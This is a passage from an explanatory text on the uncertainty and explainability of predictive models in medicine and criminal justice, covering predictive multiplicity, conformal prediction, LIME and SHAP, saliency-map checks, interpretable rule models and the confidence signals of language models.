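|---|---|---|
| Average 95% range for a patient, one recipe | 22 points | 4 points |
| Average 95% range for a patient, all recipes | 46 points | 39 points |
| Models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold, one recipe | 6% | 1% |
| Models that disagree with the majority at a 10% threshold, all recipes | 12% | 11% |

More data nearly eliminated the uncertainty from sampling but hardly touched the rest. An interval from a bootstrap of one recipe would therefore leave out most of the variation. The figure of 39 points may be too high for models that a hospital would seriously consider, since the 59,400 included some that performed badly enough to be of no clinical use. On the other hand, every model used the same six features, and a different choice of features would have added to the disagreement. (The larger training sets consisted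 of artificial patients that the researchers had generated from real ones.)

### Predictive multiplicity

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term **predictive multiplicity** for cases where models perform almost equally well overall but make conflicting predictions for individuals.

One of their examples has the same pattern as the thyroid network, which should give a warning for either feature alone but not for both. With 100 patients, 25 for each combination of the two features, a weighted sum with a threshold can classify at most three of the four groups correctly. It can do this in four ways, each 75 percent accurate and each wrong about a different group. Any two of these models disagree about 50 patients, and accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

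Marx and colleagues then looked for conflicting predictions using real rearrest data, including records journalists had gathered to investigate COMPAS. They fitted their own simple models to these data and did not test the COMPAS software. The best model had an error rate of about 33 percent. Switching to a model one percentage point less accurate could change the prediction for 17 percent of defendants. For 44 percent of defendants, at least one model within that margin contradicted the best one.

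The choice of model can affect some groups more than others. In predictions of violent rearrest, it affected 73 percent of African Americans and 37 percent of white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) found a different imbalance in risk scores for rearrest, with 98 percent of Hispanic people affected, far more than other groups.

Newer results from Catalonia are more reassuring. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied data from RisCanvi, a system that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They built 78 models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two models picked at random gave the same result for 91 percent of the people released in 2019, and all 78 gave the same result for nearly 70 percent. Most of the conflicting results were for people close to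 the threshold.

Marx and colleagues searched for any model that would reverse a given prediction, whereas Singh and Castillo compared only the models their method found. When Marx and colleagues tried a similar shortcut on the COMPAS data, the share of people with conflicting predictions dropped from 44 to 10 percent. Singh and Castillo's Catalan figures may therefore understate the problem, although their models also had to meet stricter requirements, which leaves less room for disagreement.

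Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favor the defendant. Compared with a single model, this reduced false alarms from 43 to 28 percent of the people who did not reoffend, but increased misses from 17 to 31 percent of those who did. The same policy would be a bad idea for sepsis, where a miss is usually the worse mistake.

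*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that developers retrain a model several times, measure how strongly the versions' predictions conflict in each case, and tell the user the result. This works for any type of model, but finding no conflict among a few retrained versions doesn't prove that none exists.

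### An estimate of 12 percent and a threshold of 10

Suppose a model gives a patient a 12 percent risk of sepsis, with a range of 4 to 28 percent, and the hospital treats patients above 10 percent. A screen that shows only "12%" makes treatment look like the clear choice.

By the cost formula for thresholds, a threshold of 10 percent means that a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 1, the advantage of treating a patient with risk p is

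9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1.

The advantage of treating is −0.6 at a risk of 4 percent, +0.2 at 12 percent and +1.8 at 28 percent. It rises linearly with risk, so the average advantage depends only on the average of the plausible risks. If that average is 12 percent and the clinician has to decide now, she should treat, however wide the range is.

The number on the screen may not be the average over the bootstrap models. The BMJ paper describes a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5 percent. The model's formula gave him 5.1 percent, but the bootstrap average was 4.7 percent, and using that average would reverse his decision.

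The range also shows whether more information would be worth having. Suppose the right figure for the sepsis patient is 4 percent with probability 0.4, 12 percent with probability 0.4, and 28 percent with probability 0.2, which averages 12 percent. Treatment is the wrong choice if the figure is 4 percent, and the expected net harm is then 0.6 times the harm of a false alarm. Knowing the right figure first would therefore avoid 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on average, or about a quarter of the harm of a false alarm. A quick test that established the figure could easily be worth doing, but probably not if it delayed antibiotics for hours.

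A wide range matters less if all of it falls on one side of the decision threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a 10 percent threshold, where a range of 30 to 95 percent might be acceptable because the decision would be the same throughout. A range of 5 to 30 percent is much narrower but might not be acceptable, because it crosses the threshold.

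### What intervals, prediction sets and abstention guarantee

An **interval** such as "12 percent (4 to 28)" shows epistemic uncertainty most directly. It is usually a 95 percent interval, which means that if developers drew many training sets and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals should contain the risk their method would estimate with unlimited data. The interval does not account for how the estimate might differ with other methods or at other hospitals, and if the method is badly calibrated, the interval is built around the wrong risk.

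A hospital can also calculate an interval from its own patients by checking what happened to those with a given score. The BMJ paper includes such a check for a model of breast cancer recurrence. Among patients with an estimated risk of 20 percent, the interval for the actual risk was 25 to 45 percent, which doesn't include the estimate. This kind of interval applies to everyone with the same score and ignores other differences between them.

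**Conformal prediction** produces a set of possible answers, such as a short list of diagnoses, instead of a range for the risk. Developers first choose how often the set should contain the correct answer, say 90 percent of the time. They take 99 past patients whose data were not used to train the model and record the probability the model gave each patient's correct diagnosis. The 90th highest of these probabilities becomes the cut-off. For a new patient, the system lists every diagnosis that reaches the cut-off. If the cut-off is 15 percent and the model gives pneumonia 55 percent, heart failure 25 percent and a clot in the lung 12 percent, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure.

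This works because the probability the model gives the new patient's correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, provided she comes from the same population as the other 99. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being in the top 90. The argument holds even for a poor or badly calibrated model, which produces longer lists, but it fails if the hospital's patient population changes.

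The 90 percent is an average over patients and does not apply to each of them. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for 855 of 900 patients with common conditions and for only 45 of 100 with rare ones. It is then right for 900 of 1,000 patients, as guaranteed, but misses the diagnosis for 55 of the 100 with rare conditions. For a yes-or-no question, the guarantee can be almost worthless. Where 2.9 percent of patients have sepsis, a system that always answers "no sepsis" is right 97 percent of the time and so meets the guarantee. Developers can prevent this by setting separate cut-offs for patients with and without sepsis, but the system will then list both answers more often.

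With **abstention**, the system gives no estimate if its uncertainty exceeds a set limit. Barreñada and colleagues mention a rule that requires the equivalent of at least 10 past patients behind each prediction. The system could also withhold a recommendation whenever the interval includes the threshold, as it does for the patient with the 12 percent estimate. Developers can measure the error rate on the cases that remain, and it should hold for similar cases in future. That rate doesn't cover the patients left out, whom the clinician has to assess without the system's help.

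Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. The BMJ paper cites a model that predicts which cancer patients will need urgent care after starting chemotherapy. Its estimates were more uncertain for Black patients than for other groups, so a strict abstention rule would have left more of them without a prediction.

### Whether to show the range

In the BMJ paper, Riley and colleagues argue that developers should always quantify this uncertainty. Doing so helps hospitals and regulators judge whether a model is good enough to use and spot groups for whom it has too little data. It also gives doctors an answer when patients ask how sure they are. One member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant's figure of a "70% chance of survival" and wondered how reliable it was. This person thought that knowing the range might have led to a different treatment,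 and that telling patients about the uncertainty was "ethically mandatory".

The same paper also discusses objections to showing patients these ranges. A risk of 30 percent is already hard to explain, because nobody knows whether the patient will be among the 30 in 100 who have the outcome or the 70 who don't. A range around the 30 percent adds further uncertainty, which may increase anxiety or reduce trust in the doctor. People also respond to the same range differently. Suppose the estimated risk of prostate cancer is 0.5 percent, with a range of 0.1 to 10 percent. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might worry about the 10 percent. Riley and colleagues therefore recommend against showing ranges to patients by default.

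These objections are weaker for professionals, who need to know when an estimate is too uncertain to settle a decision. Often they can't find out, because a hospital needs the bootstrap models, the original training data or similar details from the developer to calculate a new patient's range, and most tools provide only the final number.

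## What explanations added afterwards show and miss

Many systems show an explanation beside the final number, such as a bar chart of the features that raised the score or an X-ray with one area highlighted. A separate program produces this display after the model calculates its output, so it is called a **post-hoc explanation**. Developers hope that such displays will make opaque models acceptable to professionals. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (Qi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lists opacity among the obstacles that keep cancer models out of hospitals, and explainable AI among the possible remedies.

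An invented sepsis model with two yes-or-no features makes it easier to compare the common methods.

| High lactate (A) | Fast heart rate (B) | Risk of sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% |
| Yes | No | 30% |
| No | Yes | 20% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |

High lactate alone adds 20 points, and a fast heart rate alone adds 10. Together they add 60, so half of the rise comes from the combination. A clinician seeing a patient with both would want to know that.

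### LIME and its neighborhood

LIME fits a simple model around a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier without looking inside. For the patient with both features, it works as follows:

1. It makes altered copies of the case with some features switched off. With two features there are only four versions.
2. It runs the model on each version and records the output.
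3. It gives each version a weight according to its similarity to the original. Say the original counts fully, a copy with one change counts half and a copy with two changes counts a quarter.
4. It fits a weighted sum to the four outputs, as closely as those weights allow.

The result is 40 points for lactate and 30 for heart rate. These numbers depend heavily on step 3, even when the model stays the same. If all four versions count equally, the result is 35 and 25, and if the copy with two changes counts for almost nothing, it approaches 50 and 40.

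A weighted sum can't represent the interaction, so the fit is also imperfect. The version with 40 and 30 gives a patient with neither feature a risk of about −3 percent. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME may be unable to produce a faithful explanation where a model is strongly nonlinear close to the case, and they suggest telling the user how well the explanation fits the model there.

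A real case has too many possible altered copies to test them all, so LIME tests a random sample, and a second run can give a different explanation. Developers can fix the random numbers so that every run gives the same explanation, but *LIMEtree* (2020), which proposes an alternative, calls this "an illusion of stability".

### SHAP and the missing interaction

SHAP divides the difference between a patient's score and a baseline among the features. Its method comes from game theory, where **Shapley values** divide a team's winnings among the players. In principle, the method adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

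- If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 30 percent, which is 20 points. Heart rate then raises it to 70, which is 40 points.
- If heart rate comes first, it raises the risk from 10 to 20 percent, which is 10 points. Lactate then adds 50.

Lactate therefore gets (20 + 50)/2 = 35 points and heart rate gets (40 + 10)/2 = 25. They sum to 60, the whole rise from 10 to 70. For any number of features M, the value for feature i is

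φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum covers every group S of the other features, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the output when the model knows only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that no other way of assigning points has three desirable properties at once. The points add up to the prediction, absent features get nothing, and a feature never loses points when the model changes to rely on it more.

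SHAP hides the 30-point interaction by adding 15 points of it to each feature. In a second model, lactate alone gives a risk of 45 percent, heart rate alone gives 35 percent and both together give 70 percent. This model has no interaction, yet its Shapley values are also 35 for lactate and 25 for heart rate. If the same patient had a normal heart rate, however, the risk would be 30 percent in the first model and 45 percent in the second. A clinician who sees "heart rate: +25" can't tell which model she is using.

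The 46 features of the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion groups, so the software usually has to estimate the SHAP values. Most models also can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills the gap with that feature's values from other patients. The usual shortcut treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible combinations such as a pregnant 80-year-old.

The baseline is usually the average prediction. In an example from *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, the average risk is 10 percent and one patient's risk is 15 percent. Age adds 2 percentage points, blood pressure adds 4 and medications subtract 1. The guide warns against using such values to show how a variable relates to risk in general, and says the "average" patient may not resemble a typical case.

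### Saliency maps and counterfactuals

A **saliency map** colors an image by how much each part matters to the output. The simplest version calculates the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of the image to get a cleaner map. Grad-CAM, which researchers often use for X-rays, uses the coarser grid of values in one of the network's last layers to highlight the areas that raise the score for a particular diagnosis.

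A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the case that would have changed the result, such as "had your income been €5,000 higher, the loan would have been granted". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed these in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand an automated decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

Unlike a LIME weight, a counterfactual is exactly true of the model, and anyone who can run the model can check it. But there are usually several counterfactuals for the same output. Suppose the invented sepsis model triggers an alert at 50 percent. For the patient with both features, a normal heart rate would have prevented the alert, and so would a normal lactate. A screen that shows only the heart rate counterfactual makes heart rate look like the reason for the alert.

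### When the methods disagree

LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the invented patient but ranked the features in the same order. With real models, their rankings often differ. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often seen conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted toward the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

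The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk categories from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features tended to run in opposite directions for several defendants. When the methods ranked the top 11 words for a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10 percent of the time. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which regions mattered (a rank correlation of 0.90), while two gradient methods showed essentially no agreement about pixels (0.001).

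Krishna and colleagues also asked people who work with these methods which explanation they would rely on when two conflicted. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or did not know what to do.

Explanation methods still disagree when applied to newer models. *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) compared five methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts. SHAP and LIME agreed more than any other pair, with an average score of 0.31, where 1 is full agreement.

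Explanations can also differ between models that give the same answers. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) trained three types of neural network to detect lung cancer. Their predictions were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25. The networks may have relied on different parts of the scans, as the work on predictive multiplicity would suggest, or LIME may have been unstable. This comparison can't show which. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines the same problem with SHAP and attributes it to differences between model types.

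Some researchers now treat disagreement between explanation methods as useful information. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool that displays several methods side by side, on the view that agreement indicates a robust explanation and disagreement marks cases to investigate, for example because features interact or data are scarce. Disagreement seems a sensible warning sign, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When LIME counts all four versions of the invented patient equally, it agrees exactly with SHAP, and both hide the interaction. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but that agreement would have the same weakness.

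A more direct approach is to measure how much of the model an explanation captures. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turned the output of four explanation methods into predictors and checked how well these reproduced the original model. SHAP did best and LIME worst, partly because LIME's fitting procedure shrinks its weights. This is a reason to prefer SHAP for this purpose, but it may still be wrong about a given patient.

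### Maps that survive randomized weights

Saliency maps are persuasive because they often highlight the object a person would look at. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the highlighting depends on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

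The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the model's layers, but maps from a method called guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomized. For two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds of randomization, even though the maps' numerical values had changed considerably.

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorize the answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. The researchers point out that an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training, produces similar pictures.

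*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. The method can therefore reflect what a network has learned, but a user can't tell from an ordinary image and its map whether it has done so. The problem also appears in more recent work. *FedXCrop* (2026) ran the check on a plant disease classifier, using 40 images of apple leaves. After the researchers randomized the final classifying layer and the block before it, SmoothGrad's maps still had a correlation of 0.81 with the originals, compared with 0.37 for Grad-CAM.

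*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing these checks necessary but not sufficient. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines an explanation as *faithful* if it identifies all the image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. To test this, researchers have removed the pixels that a method ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than random rankings, although later work found that the way pixels are removed can distort such results.

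In practice, a hospital needs to know whether a map helps to catch wrong outputs. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital. They tested both networks on images from that hospital, another US hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per network. Both networks' Grad-CAM maps passed the randomization check. On images where radiologists had marked the abnormality, the brightest point of the better network's map fell inside the marked area 57.5 percent of the time. When radiologists were asked to mark a single point, their point fell inside the area 88.8 percent of the time.

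The researchers also measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest rather than on the image border or the patient's arms. This measure would help identify wrong outputs if they came with odd maps. At the original hospital, its AUC for separating correct from false alarms was 0.48 for one network and 0.52 for the other, both close to guessing. The network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the alarm threshold, did better, at 0.65 and 0.66. Adding the map measure to this confidence never improved the AUC by more than about 0.01.

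In Hanoi, 57 percent of one network's alarms were false. Keeping only the half of the alarms with the highest scores relative to their thresholds reduced this to 42 percent, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50 percent. At the original hospital, selecting by map slightly increased the share of false alarms.

The map measure is fairly crude, since a network that relies on a chest drain would also produce a map centered on the chest. A radiologist might notice the drain, but the measure could not. However, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which all seven saliency methods located findings on chest X-rays significantly worse than radiologists did, so the weak localization is not unique to this experiment.

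### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Better software may fix some of these failures, but others follow from the mathematics. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined methods that are **complete**, meaning that the points add up to the difference between the output and the average output. SHAP is complete, and so is a popular method for neural networks called integrated gradients. (The theorem also requires a second property, linearity, which both methods have.)

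The problem appears even in a model with one feature. Suppose a model estimates risk from body temperature alone, with an average output of 10 percent and an output of 30 percent for a patient at 39°C. Completeness requires temperature to get the whole difference, +20 points. Two models can fit this description and still differ at 39.5°C, where one gives a risk of 35 percent and the other gives 20 percent. Temperature gets +20 at 39°C in both, so this number does not show whether a slightly higher temperature would raise or lower the estimated risk.

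Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any behavior of the model near the patient and any number of points assigned to a feature, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains a model that combines the two. In the worst case, a user who has only the points can therefore do no better than guess whether increasing a feature would raise the output, or whether the feature has any effect near this patient. The theorem applies to ordinary neural networks, which are flexible enough. The methods do answer such questions correctly for linear models, which are too inflexible for the theorem to apply.

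A worst-case theorem doesn't rule out that SHAP works well on the models people actually train. The researchers tested this on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each, changed one feature at a time to see how the output responded, and compared the response with the attributions. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

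They advise deciding on the exact question and then running the model many times to answer it. For instance, a developer might want to know whether a ten-pixel watermark affects an X-ray classifier. If the model's output changes gradually, about 20,000 runs would detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. A computer can do that quickly, but a clinician at the bedside would need a tool that someone had already built to run these tests.

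### Attributions are not causes

Even a perfect attribution describes only the model. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians explanations from a network that predicts which hospital patients will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. In their example, the amount of oxygen one patient was receiving contributed most to the prediction. This is a sensible input, because staff give more oxygen to patients who are struggling to breathe.

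In the counterfactual for the same patient, a lower heart rate, slower breathing, higher blood pressure and less delivered oxygen would have moved the score out of the highest-risk group. This is true of the model, but a clinician who turned down the oxygen would improve the score while endangering the patient. Similarly, a drug that slows the heart would lower the score in the invented sepsis model from 70 to 30 percent without treating any infection.

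Few clinicians would make that mistake with oxygen, but other statements are easier to misread. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated explanations of a heart disease model, including "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This statement only describes how the model's output changes when someone enters a different cholesterol value, though it reads like the result of a drug trial. The real effect of lowering a patient's cholesterol could be larger or smaller. An attribution for the pneumonia model would likewise list asthma as lowering the risk, which describes the model accurately but would be dangerous to use as medical advice.

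Loan applicants are in a somewhat better position, because they want to change the bank's decision. If the bank keeps the same model and nothing else about the applicant changes, earning €5,000 more will get the loan approved, whether or not income affects repayment. In practice, other things do change. Someone who switches jobs for a higher salary also has a shorter history with her employer, which may count against her in the model.

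### What developers gain from explanations

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept most of these criticisms and still find the explanations useful for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorts online posts by whether they are about Christianity or atheism. It was 94 percent accurate on test data but only 57 percent accurate on websites about the two subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of these were about atheism.

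The researchers compared the original classifier with a version trained on cleaned data, which was less accurate on the original test (89 percent) but more accurate on the websites (69 percent). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the original, but most of the paid online workers who looked at explanations correctly picked the cleaned version. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning marked words that the classifier should ignore. After three rounds of about 3.6 minutes each, the classifier did much better on the websites.

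In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its 20 training images stood in snow. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment was small, and the planted fault was easy to recognize. *LIMEtree* also questions the details, because LIME removed patches of snow by replacing them with their average color, which is off-white and still looks like snow.

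The case for using explanations in debugging is still fairly strong. A developer doesn't need every explanation to be right, since she can test a suspicion by deleting the word or covering the drain and then retraining. She can also look at hundreds of cases, whereas a clinician usually has one patient and no way to run such a test. The clinicians' favorable ratings in Brown and colleagues' survey don't show whether explanations make clinicians' decisions more accurate.

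### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models from the start. An explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it matches the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which one.

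What explanations added afterwards miss would matter less if black boxes were much more accurate than interpretable models. Rudin holds that the difference is often small or absent for records with meaningful features, such as age, diagnoses and prior arrests. She therefore wants institutions to avoid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well.

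The evidence mostly supports her on such data. Caruana and colleagues' additive model matched or beat the black boxes on pneumonia, and logistic regression had the same AUC as a neural network in the thrombosis study. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) reports the accuracy of four types of model on new cases from three standard datasets.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network |
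|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending after prison | 60.0% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 71.5% |
| Bad loans | 83.5% | 82.9% | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| Income above $50,000 | 83.0% | 84.3% | 85.6% | 83.6% |

Logistic regression loses almost nothing on loans and less than three points on income, but about 15 points on reoffending. The loss on reoffending is large, but other interpretable models, such as an additive model or a small tree, might recover some of it.

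Rudin's position is harder to defend for images and text. A weighted sum of pixels would be easy to write down but useless for reading X-rays, and Ribeiro and colleagues had already objected that a model with five to ten features would be unsuitable for text. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model designed to be easier to interpret. It maps how much each patch of an image contributes, and its maps do change when the researchers randomize the weights. But if a patch contained both a collapsed lung and a chest drain, the map would not show a doctor which of the two had mattered.

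### Rules that overlap or say too much

Readable rules can also mislead. Siala and colleagues looked for two faults in models made of if-then rules, which many people regard as the clearest example of interpretability.

The first fault is **negative overlap**, where two rules apply to the same case but give different answers. Suppose one rule is "if lactate is above 2, then high risk" and another is "if age is below 40, then low risk". Both apply to a 35-year-old with a lactate of 3, so the software needs another way to resolve the conflict. A clinician who reads only the first rule would think it explained a high-risk rating, or would be puzzled by a low-risk one.

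The researchers trained rule sets with two existing programs, Orange and Boomer. On average, about half of the pairs of rules with different answers overlapped in Orange's models, and 99 percent did in Boomer's. Boomer's figure is unsurprising because the program deliberately combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy.

The other fault is **redundancy**. In the same paper's example, a rule requires a salary above zero and an age above 10. Only adults have salaries in these data, so the age condition does nothing, but a reader would naturally assume that age matters. Decision trees can't have negative overlap, because each case follows a single path, yet they often have redundant conditions. The researchers finished analyzing 175 classification trees from scikit-learn, a widely used program, and found that every tree had conditions they could remove without changing its answers, given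 the other rules. On average, these made up a third of all conditions. In trees from a program that searches for the best possible tree, about 10 percent of conditions were redundant, counting only trees that had any.

Post-hoc rules have similar faults. Anchors, a method from the developers of LIME, explains a prediction with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient for it. Siala and colleagues generated these rules for the three datasets in the table and found conflicts in every model. For logistic regression on reoffending, about 8 percent of the pairs of rules that gave different answers overlapped. A rule given as the reason for one defendant's high-risk rating could therefore also fit a defendant rated low-risk.

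These results weaken the claim that a rule-based model is self-explanatory, but they don't make it as opaque as a black box. Because the rules are exact, software can search them for every conflict and every unnecessary condition. Siala and colleagues' program often did this within seconds or minutes, though it ran out of time on some models. A developer can then delete the unnecessary conditions before anyone uses the model. Conflicts take more work because someone has to decide which rule should apply.

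## Why language models that explain themselves are still hard to interpret

Language models give their answers and reasons in ordinary prose, which software can't check for conflicts as reliably as it can check if-then rules. A doctor can ask a model for a diagnosis, the reasons for it and how likely it is to be right, and get a fluent reply to each question. But the model produces all three replies by predicting text, so the explanation isn't necessarily more reliable than the diagnosis.

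### What the probabilities refer to

A language model writes in **tokens**, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score z for every token it could write next, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T).

*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the next step as a weighted random choice of token. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. T is the **temperature**, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice. At a temperature of 0, the software takes the most likely token.

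Suppose the text so far is "The most likely diagnosis is", and the model's scores for the next word are 2 for "pneumonia", 1 for "bronchitis" and 0 for "asthma". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "pneumonia" to 87 percent, although nothing about the patient has changed. Both figures are probabilities that the next word is "pneumonia", and neither has to match the share of such patients who have the disease.

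Long medical terms make the probabilities even harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a reaction to certain drugs. The model wrote the term as five tokens: "Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity". It gave "Ant" a low probability, but the other tokens were easy to predict once "Ant" was in the text. The average probability was therefore 0.754, which looks like fairly high confidence.

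Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them gives a very different result. If the first token had a probability of 0.2 and the other four had 0.95 each (invented figures), the average would be 0.80 and the product 0.16. The product is the probability of writing exactly this term, but a model that divides its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" will give each a low probability, even though they are the same diagnosis.

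### The same question asked twice

Software usually picks a language model's tokens partly by chance, so two users can get different answers to the same question. Answers often vary even at a temperature of 0, the setting that should prevent this. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on US appeals cases in which the judges had split two to one. Each question summarized the facts and both sides' arguments and asked which party should win. They asked each of three models every question 20 times at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 changed its answer between runs for 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o for 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 for 50.4 percent.

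The models are proprietary, so the researchers could only suggest causes, one of which is rounding. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001, depending on which pair it adds first, and the order can vary when many processors share the work. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text builds on that choice.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in the weight given to each argument. A lawyer who asks the model once therefore gets a competent analysis and no sign that another run might favor the other party. If a model picks the same party in 14 of 20 runs, two lawyers who each ask once will get opposite answers 42 percent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

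These were 2024 models, and the questions were hard enough to divide judges, so answers to routine questions should vary less. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 "decision models", a new kind of product that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text. Across three runs, the models chose the same answer every time on 92.3 to 100 percent of 1,273 medical exam questions. The researchers did not rerun the ordinary language models they used for comparison, so the result doesn't show how stable those models' answers are.

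A model can give the same answer twice with different probabilities. One decision model, JEV, repeated its answer for 98 percent of the questions but returned identical probabilities for only 45 percent. The changes were small, averaging about 1.5 percentage points. But if a hospital accepted answers above 90 percent and sent the rest for review, an answer at 89 percent in one run and 91 percent in the next would be reviewed the first time and accepted the second.

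### Signals of confidence

A user can look for signs of confidence in the token probabilities, a percentage the model writes when asked, or the agreement between repeated answers. All three give some information, but how much depends on the model and the task.

Token probabilities work fairly well on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter rather than a long term. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. For GPT-4o, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.87 with the token probability and 0.70 with the percentage the model stated. For Phi-3-Mini, the weakest model, the figures were 0.71 and 0.51. When GPT-4o's token probability rounded to 100 percent, 98 percent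 of its answers were right, compared with 66 percent of its other answers.

Many users can't see token probabilities, however. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and Gemini models because their developers did not provide these probabilities at the time. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) also notes that token probabilities become less reliable after developers train a model on people's preferences between answers, a common step in making a chatbot.

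Decision models are designed to give a probability with each answer, but these probabilities are more reliable in some products than in others. Freyer and colleagues examined answers with a stated probability of at least 90 percent. For JEV, the average stated probability of these answers was 98.2 percent, and 98.3 percent of them were right. For Solar Decide, the average was 97.9 percent, but only 89.2 percent were right. A hospital that accepted all such answers would get an error rate between 1.7 and 12.8 percent, depending on which of the 13 models it had bought. Overall, the best decision model was right 89.1 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent for the best language model.

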